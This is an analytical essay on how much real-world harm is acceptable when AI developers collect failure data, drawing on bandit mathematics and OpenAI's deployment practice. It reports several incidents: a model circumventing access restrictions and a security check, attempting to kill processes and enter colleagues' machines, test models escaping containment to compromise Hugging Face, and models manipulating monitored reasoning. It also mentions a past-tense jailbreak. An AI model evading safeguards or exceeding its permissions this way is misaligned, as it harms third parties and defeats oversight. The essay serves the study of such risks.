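# How much deployment harm is acceptable to collect failure data for safety training

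## What a released model reveals and whom it can harm

Deployment harm is the harm an AI system does once people are using it. Developers test a system before release and correct the faults they find, but some faults appear only in real use. To train those away, developers need failure data, which are records of harmful or unwanted behaviour used to train or test later versions. A failure has to happen before anyone can record it, and it often harms someone. How much harm is acceptable depends on what developers can learn only from real use, and on who gets hurt.

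### How developers use failure data

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company works to improve its chatbot's replies to people in mental distress. Staff first define the harm, then measure how often it occurs in real conversations and in tests. Outside clinicians check the definitions. The company then retrains the model, changes the product around it, and measures again. OpenAI wrote guides to what good and bad replies look like, and more than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating replies from different models. Clinicians who rated the same reply agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even expert labels are quite noisy.

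A labelled failure becomes a training example when it is paired with the reply the model should have given. Developers can also use it to correct a filter, a separate program that blocks outputs it scores as too severe. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that some content had slipped through because the filter underrated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. The failed conversation can become a test for every later model. After its work on distress, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for future releases.

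Rare failures are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that frequency, a detector that classifies 99 per cent of messages correctly raises about a hundred false alarms for every true one, so a filter for rare harms may stop mostly harmless outputs.

### Why tests before release miss some failures

Even very long testing can miss some kinds of failure. Statisticians treat this like counting animal species. They estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If eight kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the next session has about a 0.8 per cent chance of showing a new one.

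An estimate like this can be too low by luck, so a careful developer will want a confidence bound, which is a limit computed from data that the true value respects with a stated probability. In the simplest case, 1,000 sessions produce no failures. The developer can then put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a system that failed in 0.3 per cent of sessions would get through 1,000 without a failure only about one time in twenty. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure that holds at every point in testing simultaneously. A developer can therefore check it after each session and stop when it is low enough, which would invalidate the guarantee of an ordinary bound. But the bound counts trivial and fatal new failures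 alike, and even a low bound can allow many failures. At a million sessions a day, a chance of 1 in 10,000 means about a hundred sessions a day with a kind of failure that never appeared in testing.

Real users also send requests that no tester thought of, and some are trying to break the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training. Unlike a fixed list of test questions, an attacker who meets a refusal can adapt, rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps until something works.

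Other faults appear in long conversations. OpenAI found that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. In 2026 OpenAI still described recognizing risks that become clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

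Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently then. For OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real traffic as tests, and nearly all of the material in some traditional test sets. OpenAI's remedy is deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model to see how it would have answered, without showing users the answers. This removes most of the clues that give a test away, but is likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The simulation also doesn't show how a user would have reacted to the new answer. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before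 Release by Simulating Deployment*, the replay keeps a conversation up to one of the user's messages, generates the next reply and stops.

Sometimes the user's reaction is the only evidence of a failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, and then to assess whether the chatbot had caused it. In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, without specifying whether to delete whole rows. The chatbot supplied code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or making a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the code could have recognized that it was risky, but not that it was wrong for this user.

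### Release as exploration

A flagged output is a response or action that a filter has marked as possibly harmful and would normally withhold. The developer can still read, label and discuss a withheld output, but nobody runs the code or follows the advice, so there is no evidence of its effect. To get that evidence, the developer has to let the output through, which means showing or executing it and observing what happens.

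Exploration means taking an action partly to learn from it. Its standard mathematical model is the bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the result of the option chosen. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe the dilemma as a balance between staying with the option that did best in the past and trying others that might do better. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) compares this to experiments on treatments, where a doctor learns how a patient fares on the treatment given but never how the same patient would have fared on the other one.

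The rule by which a system chooses its action in each situation is its policy. "Withhold everything the filter flags" is a policy, and so is "let one flagged output in a thousand through". The baseline is the policy or system already in use, against which a developer compares a new one. Regret measures the cost of learning as the total shortfall against always having chosen the best option. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) writes the payoff of option *a* in round *i* as *u*ₐⁱ. Over *n* rounds,

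regret = maxₐ (*u*ₐ¹ + … + *u*ₐⁿ) − (total payoff actually received).

If the best machine would have paid 1,000 over a hundred rounds and the gambler collected 940, the regret is 60.

A gambler who always plays the machine that looks best so far can do badly, because one unlucky pull on the best machine may make him abandon it for good. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this example to argue for deliberate exploration, and shows that a good policy can hold regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option, to the order of √(*AT*) for *A* options and *T* rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds then only about doubles the regret, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. A filter that withholds everything it flags has the same problem as the gambler, because if it wrongly blocks some harmless class of answers, no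 observed outcome will correct the mistake.

Much of this mathematics has been used to choose advertisements and arrange web pages, where a failed experiment loses a click. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, warned that systems which experiment on their own were reaching services such as transport, on which large populations depend. In those services, regret is an incomplete measure because it lets good results offset bad ones. A policy can have low regret over a year and still injure many people in its first week. A harm budget is a separate limit, fixed in advance, on the harm that may occur while the system is learning.

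In *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024) define the value of a way of testing as the information it is expected to yield, minus the harm it is expected to do, minus the money and labour it is expected to require. Harm is a weighted sum over different values, such as privacy and fairness. All of these quantities are forecasts, and somebody has to choose the weights. The expression also averages over people, and Gupta and colleagues point out that two tests with the same expected harm can spread it very differently.

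### Who is exposed, and who is harmed

Releasing a model only to the developer's own staff exposes the fewest people. Staff know that the system is unfinished and can report what they see within minutes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. But staff are few, they use the system for their own work, and they will seldom resemble users such as lonely teenagers or fraudsters.

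Testing with volunteers comes closer to ordinary use. A volunteer is anyone who agrees to try a system knowing that it may fail, which can include paid testers but not uninformed customers. OpenAI, which favours gradual release as a way to learn, wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it may limit riskier models to trusted users. Volunteers are also a skewed sample, since people who sign up to test software tend to be confident with it.

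The general public provides the full range of use but has agreed to the least. Many ChatGPT users have a setting switched on that lets OpenAI improve its models with their conversations, and Williams and colleagues drew only on those users. Letting OpenAI use records of their conversations is hardly agreeing to be shown an answer that a filter would otherwise have stopped.

The people harmed may belong to none of these groups. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a faked pornographic image or the target of an impersonation. Malicious use played a part in 198 incidents. The most common source of harm to users was false statements that the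 system presented as fact. These proportions should be read with caution, because sensational deepfakes get reported but slow harms do not, and because the researchers coded the worst case where a report left the outcome unclear. They also note that an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system.

Third parties also matter because they leave little trace in the failure data. A developer sees the user's next message but not the reaction of the person the user is deceiving. In one of Sheahan's cases, a chatbot polished a plea for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The search found it only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. A count of harm that relies on users' complaints will therefore be too low, probably most of all for third parties, who never consented.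 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also observes that companies have less reason to prevent harms whose costs fall on others.

Harms also differ in how reversible they are. A wrong invoice can be corrected, but nobody can undo a death or, in practice, the publication of someone's private messages. Many cases depend on circumstances. The deleted spreadsheet rows are an annoyance if there is a backup, but may be a permanent loss if there isn't. Bad medical advice may be harmless if someone corrects it within the hour. Adding up regret treats all of these harms as amounts that later gains can offset, which is reasonable for invoices but not for deaths. Even when harm is reversible, the person who bears it today is often not the person the improved model protects next year.

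### An invented example and six answers

Suppose a developer runs an assistant whose filter withholds 2,000 outputs a day. Real cases have the same structure. The developer thinks that 1 in 20 of these outputs would do harm if shown, and that the rest would be harmless and perhaps useful. The filter's records alone cannot confirm this estimate, because nobody has observed the effect of any withheld output. Should the developer let some of the outputs through to find out, and if so, how many, to whom, and when should it stop?

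There are six main answers to the question of how much harm is acceptable:

- The developer should release on a small scale, watch closely, and withdraw the system when harm appears.
- Learning may cost no more than a set fraction of what the baseline already achieves.
- The developer should set a harm budget for the whole release beforehand and stop before exceeding it.
- Some reversible harm may be tolerable, but the developer may not risk any irreversible harm.
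- The developer should collect failures by means that do not expose the public, such as replayed conversations and paid testers.
- The amount is not the developer's to set, and the decision belongs to the people exposed or to the state.

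## The view that developers should release on a small scale and withdraw when harm appears

The large AI companies already do roughly this. They use phased release, in which they offer a system to a growing share of users and decide at each stage whether to expand, hold or withdraw the release. Anthropic first offered a version of Claude that operates a browser to a small pilot group, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. OpenAI has defended phased release at some length, calling it iterative deployment.

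### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI does not assume that anyone can work out every problem of alignment, the task of making an AI system act as people intend, from theory alone. It therefore wants to test systems in the real world in small steps and measure the results before and after each release. But someone who accepts that theory is limited could just as well conclude that developers should release nothing until it improves.

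The view also depends heavily on a premise about the pace of progress. OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, would arrive at a single moment, when toy systems gave way to world-changing ones. If that were right, today's systems would teach us little about the one that matters, and the best preparation would be to practise by treating them with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. In that case, the faults of this year's model should resemble those of next year's, and they appear while the stakes are lower. OpenAI concludes that deployment aids safety, because developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It also gives reasons unrelated to failure data: society gets time to adapt, and people can use the models.

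OpenAI's example of its older thinking is GPT-2, a text generator that it announced in February 2019. The company feared malicious uses and at first withheld the full model. It published a small version immediately, larger ones over the following months, and the complete model in November. This was also a staged release, but the stages were model sizes, and anyone could download and keep each version. OpenAI could hold back the larger versions, but like any developer that publishes a model for download, it could not withdraw the ones it had already released. ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so the company can limit who uses a new model and can switch it off.

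OpenAI qualifies the argument by calling lessons from earlier models and other training methods useful but not definitive for future systems. It also foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits. It would probably test these in secure settings and might release only tools or technologies they had produced. It acknowledges that people who expected sudden progress could see the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while people who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

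### A long-running model inside OpenAI

The most detailed example of this approach comes from July 2026, when OpenAI described its internal use of a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited group monitored access to the model, which soon did things that the company's tests had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for posting them on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. It followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have kept it off outside sites, and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

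In another case, the model found that other systems had solved a problem but that their solutions were private, and it tried to get them. A security check blocked the attempt, and the model worked around the check. It described this purpose openly in its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

The existing controls were poorly suited to such behaviour because they judged one action at a time. Each step towards a bad outcome can look acceptable, and a system that keeps trying for hours has many chances to find a sequence the controls allow.

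OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It reports that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use, though it gives no figures. It also found that its models tended to forget instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The failure data therefore helped identify a likely cause, as well as supplying examples to penalize. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

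Before restoring access, OpenAI rebuilt a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI points out that the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing twice, because its behaviour varies from run to run and the reconstructions were imperfect. OpenAI also already knew about these situations, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch an unfamiliar failure.

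The judgement of severity is also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, it tried and failed to get into other employees' machines for no good reason. Both incidents were minor if severity means the damage done, but the first was not minor if severity includes the damage the command could have done.

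OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had observed no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. On the whole, the case supports iterative deployment. Use by a few people revealed a kind of failure that nobody had tested for, and the company had a better test and a better-trained model before it gave more people access.

But internal use still had effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the contest. The posting leaked a useful training technique, so probably nobody was harmed, but closing the page would have been just as ineffective if it had leaked a customer's medical records.

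KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident a day after publishing this account. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The models had no ordinary users at the time, yet they still harmed an outsider. The number of users is a reasonable measure of a release's scale when the system only answers questions, but it may be a very poor measure of how many people are exposed when the system can act on other computers.

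### OpenAI's stages and reviews since the incident

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the procedure the company adopted after the Hugging Face incident. The procedure has three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

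日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in Japanese, gives the fullest summary of OpenAI's safeguards for models in development. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's chat, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Before allowing this, the company tests how well the model is aligned and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, partly by replaying past coding sessions.

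Public release brings many more kinds of user, some hostile. Before this release, OpenAI runs further tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. Afterward, it also investigates accounts, which can reveal misuse spread across several accounts that no single conversation would show.

The benefit of withdrawing a model depends partly on how fast the developer can do it. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and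 a job pauses automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet. These measures should make a repeat of the September incident much shorter. However, if no detector recognizes a harm, somebody must notice it and decide to act before the central control can be used.

OpenAI has also held models back before release. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In September, the company confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's safety standard. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson,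 2026) gives the reasons: in tests, the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

Other changes also move the decision earlier. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes an alignment test that models in the Astra line must pass before employees can use them more widely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a large reinforcement learning run. In November, the company began admitting assessors from four outside organizations, including Apollo Research and METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says these organizations will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

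In the original argument, much of the learning came after release. OpenAI still expects use to reveal faults that tests miss, but it now asks for considerably more evidence before anyone outside the company uses a model.

### How much harm the procedure allows

None of these rules specifies how much harm is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the gravest risks, forbids the company to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The same standard applies during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework leaves it to them to decide how much protection is sufficient.

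A developer that names no amount still ends up with one. Take the invented developer whose filter withholds 2,000 outputs a day, of which about 1 in 20 would do harm. Suppose it lets 20 a day through, so that on average one person a day comes to harm, and suppose it withdraws the system after the first harm it hears about. Let *r* be the number of harmful outputs a day, *q* the chance that any one of them comes to the developer's notice, and *d* the number of days from that notice to withdrawal. Then

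expected harms before withdrawal = 1/*q* + *r* × *d*.

The first term counts the harms up to and including the first one noticed, and the second counts those that occur while the developer reacts. If one harm in ten is noticed and withdrawal takes a week, the total is 10 + 7 = 17.

If the developer lets through ten times as many outputs, the total rises to 10 + 70 = 80, so starting small clearly helps. But if it lets through a tenth as many, the total falls only to 10.7. A smaller release reduces the harm done during the delay. The harm done before anyone notices stays the same and is spread over a longer time (about a hundred days in this case), so the developer can reduce it only by watching more closely.

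In practice, developers will often wait for more than one report before they withdraw anything, which raises the total harm further. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. What developers learn from one escape may well justify the harm, but a rule of "withdraw, repair and try again" does not by itself set the number of escapes at which the harm outweighs the lessons.

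### Problems that stay hidden

As *q* approaches zero, 1/*q* grows without limit. The best-known objection to learning by trial and error concerns this situation, in which nobody sees the failures that matter most.

Companies have commercial reasons to repair faults that their customers notice. If customers noticed every dangerous fault in AI, ordinary business would probably deal with them. The objection is that catastrophe is therefore most likely to come from faults that developers can't catch by releasing a system, observing it and repairing it. If so, a developer's good record with visible faults is poor evidence that it can handle the dangerous ones.

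Repairs can hide faults. If a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, some will fix bugs and others will stop their programs from reporting errors, and the dashboard will look equally good either way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, carries the same risk. It rewards answers that look good to raters, so it removes the faults they notice and tends to favour the ones they overlook. After enough rounds, the developer sees no failures and cannot easily tell whether any remain.

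Sometimes people miss a fault because they don't know what to look for or because it develops too slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no brief laboratory trial would have shown what it did to people's brains over decades. Developers releasing it in phases and reviewing it monthly would have approved it each time. Some failures also end the trials altogether because they can't be undone, so developers have no chance to improve the next version. Even a fault that they could eventually repair may take more attempts than they have time for.

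One reply is that the success of training on feedback is a matter of degree, not the all-or-nothing outcome the objection assumes. Such training repairs some faults and hides others, so whether it helps depends on the proportions. An early failure can also lead researchers to a better method, as when OpenAI discovered that its model was forgetting its instructions. Defenders of the objection answer that such middle cases are rare. In their view, most faults are either so easy to fix that developers would have fixed them anyway under commercial pressure, or so hard that more rounds of the same training won't help. The strength of the objection depends largely on how many faults fall in between, which nobody has measured.

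Another reply is that societies already cope with organizations that conceal their problems. Customers leave, competitors take over, courts intervene, and the organization usually collapses before it can endanger everyone else. This is a fair point about ordinary companies, whose power to do damage is limited, but it is much less reassuring about a system that could do great damage before customers, competitors or courts could react.

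The most practical reply is that researchers can make hidden faults visible. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so that training doesn't directly reward a model for hiding a bad intention there. This written reasoning helped the company tell what the long-running model was doing when it worked around the security check.

Unfortunately, developers seem to be losing the ability to notice failures by reading a model's written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. He explains that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, that they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that they can do more without writing it down. He hopes that monitors with direct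 access to a model's internal workings will make up some of the loss. Until they do, developers may become less likely to notice failures as those failures become more damaging.

Pachocki also writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize what they have learned to new situations. This supports the first premise of OpenAI's argument, since without such a theory developers have to learn from experience. But it weakens the inference from one system to the next, because nobody can be sure that a repair will hold in a more capable model. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, Pachocki says the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people, but crossed other boundaries and went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

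The assumption that progress will be gradual also looks less secure. Pachocki expects jumps in capability over the next few years that are at least as large as the recent ones. Even when progress is smooth by most measures, a model that used to give up at an obstacle can start spending an hour getting past it. Pachocki concludes that developers should make their systems more powerful only as far as their confidence in safety allows. This rule is stricter than a promise to withdraw, because developers have to justify each increase in power before making it.

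## The view that learning may cost no more than a set fraction of current performance

A promise to withdraw a harmful release does not limit the harm it may do before then. A developer can set a limit relative to the system already in use. If that system serves people fairly well, the developer can promise that users will still get at least a set share of its benefit, such as 99 per cent, during the experiments, so that they give up at most 1 per cent for the sake of learning.

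One advantage of this view is that the developer needs to know how well the old system performs, which its records will usually show, but not how bad the new options are. A developer with a more useful system can also run more experiments. And if the developer stays within the limit, users as a group are never much worse off than if it had stopped learning.

### Conservative bandits

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces its mathematics with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants a bandit algorithm to choose what appears on the company's website. Such algorithms experiment heavily at first, and Zonlex can't afford to fall more than 10 per cent below its normal revenue at any point. The usual solution is to show the new page to only 10 per cent of visitors. But when two pages perform almost equally well, this test can take a very long time to find the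 better one, and a manager who stops it early gives up the improvement.

Let *μ*₀ be the baseline's average reward per round and *α* the fraction of it that the developer is willing to lose. The requirement is that after every round *t*, and not only at the end,

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − *α*) × *μ*₀ × *t*.

The algorithm's budget is the left side minus the right. This budget grows whenever the baseline runs, whereas a developer fixes a harm budget in advance.

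Suppose that *α* is 0.01 and the baseline earns 0.9 per round. The requirement then rises by 0.891 each round, so each baseline round adds 0.009 to the budget. A trial of an unknown option might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.891. The developer therefore needs 99 baseline rounds (0.891 / 0.009) before the first trial.

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, adapts a standard bandit method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In each round it does the following:

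1. For every option, it uses the results so far to compute a range that probably contains the option's true average reward. The range is wide for options it has seldom tried.
2. It picks the option whose range has the highest upper end. This favours options that have done well and options about which little is known. Ordinary UCB would now simply play this option.
3. It computes a lower bound on the budget that would remain after playing it. For this purpose it credits the proposed trial, and every earlier trial, with only the lower end of the option's range, or with zero if the lower end is negative.
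4. If the bound is zero or more, it plays the option. If the bound is negative, it plays the baseline.

Early trials require many baseline rounds because the lower end of the range starts at zero and stays there for some time. Suppose there is a single alternative, the confidence level is 95 per cent, and the algorithm uses the simplest of the ranges that Wu and colleagues offer. Even if the alternative earns 0.9 on average, the lower end doesn't rise above zero until the algorithm has tried the alternative 34 times, and those trials require 34 × 99 = 3,366 baseline rounds. (This range allows for very noisy results, and tighter ones exist.) After that, each trial requires fewer baseline rounds, partly because the algorithm also revalues all the earlier trials at the new lower end. If the alternative is good enough, its lower end eventually passes 0.891, and from then on each trial adds to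 the budget.

### What caution costs

Baseline rounds give the algorithm no information about the alternatives, so caution slows learning, by an amount that depends on how the algorithm builds up its budget. The simplest plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, runs the baseline until the budget could cover the worst losses an ordinary bandit algorithm might incur over the whole run, and only then experiments. Those losses grow with the square root of the number of rounds, *n*, and each unit of budget takes 1/(*αμ*₀) baseline rounds to build up. In the worst case, this plan therefore multiplies the regret by about 1/(*αμ*₀), which is 111 in the example above.

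Conservative UCB saves only enough for the next trial. It drops a clearly bad option after a number of trials that hardly depends on *n*, so the losses on bad options soon stop, and so do the baseline rounds that pay for them. With a probability that the developer can choose, the algorithm respects the limit throughout and has regret of at most the order of

√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(*αμ*₀),

where *K* is the number of alternatives and *L* grows only logarithmically with *n*. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the charge for caution, and it barely grows however long the system runs. With four alternatives, a baseline reward of 0.5, an *α* of 0.1 and a million rounds, the two terms are 2,000 and 80 if we ignore constants and logarithms. On the same reckoning, BudgetFirst's regret is 40,000.

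No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a long enough run, any algorithm that respects the limit has an expected regret of at least the larger of *K*/(51.5*αμ*₀) and √(*Kn*)/7.2 on some set of options. This is true even if the limit applies only to the total at the end. The first of these terms becomes very large as *α* approaches zero. When an adversary can choose the rewards, which is closer to the position of a filter under attack, their upper bound on the regret added by the limit rises to the order of 1/(*αμ*₀)², and they leave open whether the added regret has to be so high.

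In their simulation, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three others had 0.4. They averaged the results over about 4,000 repetitions. With *α* at 0.1, Conservative UCB did worse than ordinary UCB at first but was eventually nearly as good. Giving the algorithm the baseline's average reward in advance, instead of having it estimate that average, made little difference. An older method, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the limit in the early rounds.

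Later work suggests that most of the remaining loss comes from poor information about how the trials went. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) let one version of Conservative UCB use the true averages to check its budget, and its regret was almost as low as that of ordinary UCB. They then made two changes that don't require knowing the true averages. Their algorithm adds up the rewards the trials actually produced and subtracts a single allowance for chance, whereas the original uses a separate pessimistic estimate for each option. When the most promising option is too risky, their algorithm also tries the most promising one the budget allows before falling back on the baseline. In tests on 70 random problems, the changes cut regret by more than half even on the problem where they helped least.

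They also consider checking the limit only at intervals, as a manager might review the figures every few days. Between checks the algorithm may exceed the limit, as long as it could still get back within it by playing the baseline until the next check. In an experiment with people's ratings of jokes, checking less often brought the regret close to that of an algorithm with no limit. Like regret, a limit checked only at intervals suits losses that later gains can make up for, such as lost sales, but not injuries.

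All these guarantees concern expected rewards and hold with high probability. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, point out that a company in debt may be unwilling to accept any chance of missing its minimum. Their algorithm makes a trial only if the reward already received would be enough to meet the minimum even if the trial earned nothing. It is therefore certain to meet the minimum, and the added regret doesn't grow with time. But this certainty depends on the assumption that no reward can be below zero.

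### Actions with lasting effects

A bandit algorithm treats each round as a fresh start. But when an assistant works on someone's files for an hour, each action changes the situation it faces next. If it deletes the only copy of a spreadsheet, going back to the baseline policy won't restore the data.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to such problems. An action can look safe by its immediate reward and still lead to a state from which even the baseline performs badly, so the paper's algorithm evaluates whole policies. At the start of each period, it finds the policy that would do best if the uncertain facts were favourable. It then estimates how much reward that policy would collect if those facts were unfavourable, and adds a similarly pessimistic estimate of the reward from all earlier periods. If the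 total is below (1 − *α*) times the reward the baseline would have collected over the same time, it runs the baseline for that period.

They tested this on a simulated shop whose manager decides each month how much stock to order. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step, and the best possible policy earned 0.603. Their algorithm never broke the limit, but an ordinary learning algorithm broke it often during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when *α* was small. Caution reduces reward more here than in a bandit problem, because the number of steps spent on the baseline can grow with the square root of the length of the run.

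Garcelon and colleagues assume in their proof that the system will eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. For deployment harm, this assumption matters more than the result because it rules out permanent loss. It is reasonable for a shop, which can restock after a bad month, but it means the guarantee does not cover deaths or leaked medical records.

### Improving a system from its records

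A developer can avoid continuous experimentation by training a new policy on records from the current system and releasing it only if it is unlikely to be worse than that system. Three methods are designed to ensure this.

The oldest is to change the policy only slightly. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, mix the old policy with a candidate:

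new policy = (1 − *m*) × old policy + *m* × candidate,

so that the system makes the candidate's choice in a share *m* of its decisions. The developer knows that the candidate's choices are better on average in the situations to which the old policy leads. If the candidate took over completely, it would lead to other situations, where its choices might be much worse. While *m* is small, the situations stay mostly the same. The expected gain is proportional to *m* and the possible loss from unfamiliar situations roughly to *m*², so a small enough step is always an improvement.

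The steps can be very small. Let *A* be the candidate's average advantage, *R* the largest possible reward and *γ* the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. Setting *m* to (1 − *γ*)*A*/(4*R*) guarantees an improvement of at least *A*²/(8*R*). If *R* is 1, *γ* is 0.9 and *A* is 0.1, the system follows the candidate in one decision out of 400 and is guaranteed a gain of at least 0.00125. Kakade and Langford also assume that the learner can restart from a range of situations, which is easy in a simulator but not with real users. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), nobody had extended the guarantee of improvement at every step to function approximation, the approach that neural networks use.

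Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, found that Kakade and Langford's method needed an impractical amount of data to make even one change in a small test problem. Their method allows larger changes but tests them first. The developer chooses a minimum performance, such as the baseline's, and an acceptable chance of error, *δ*. The algorithm uses one fifth of the records to find a promising candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. To compute the bound, it gives more weight to past cases in which the candidate would have been more likely to act as the old policy did. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

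The test data must be separate, and the algorithm may use them to test only one candidate policy. If a developer tests two bad policies, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10 per cent. Repeated releases raise the same problem. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper on this point. If the chance of accepting a bad policy is at most *δ* in each round of improvement, the proven limit over *k* rounds is *kδ*. At 5 per cent a round, the limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful for a chatbot whose users keep finding new ways to misuse it.

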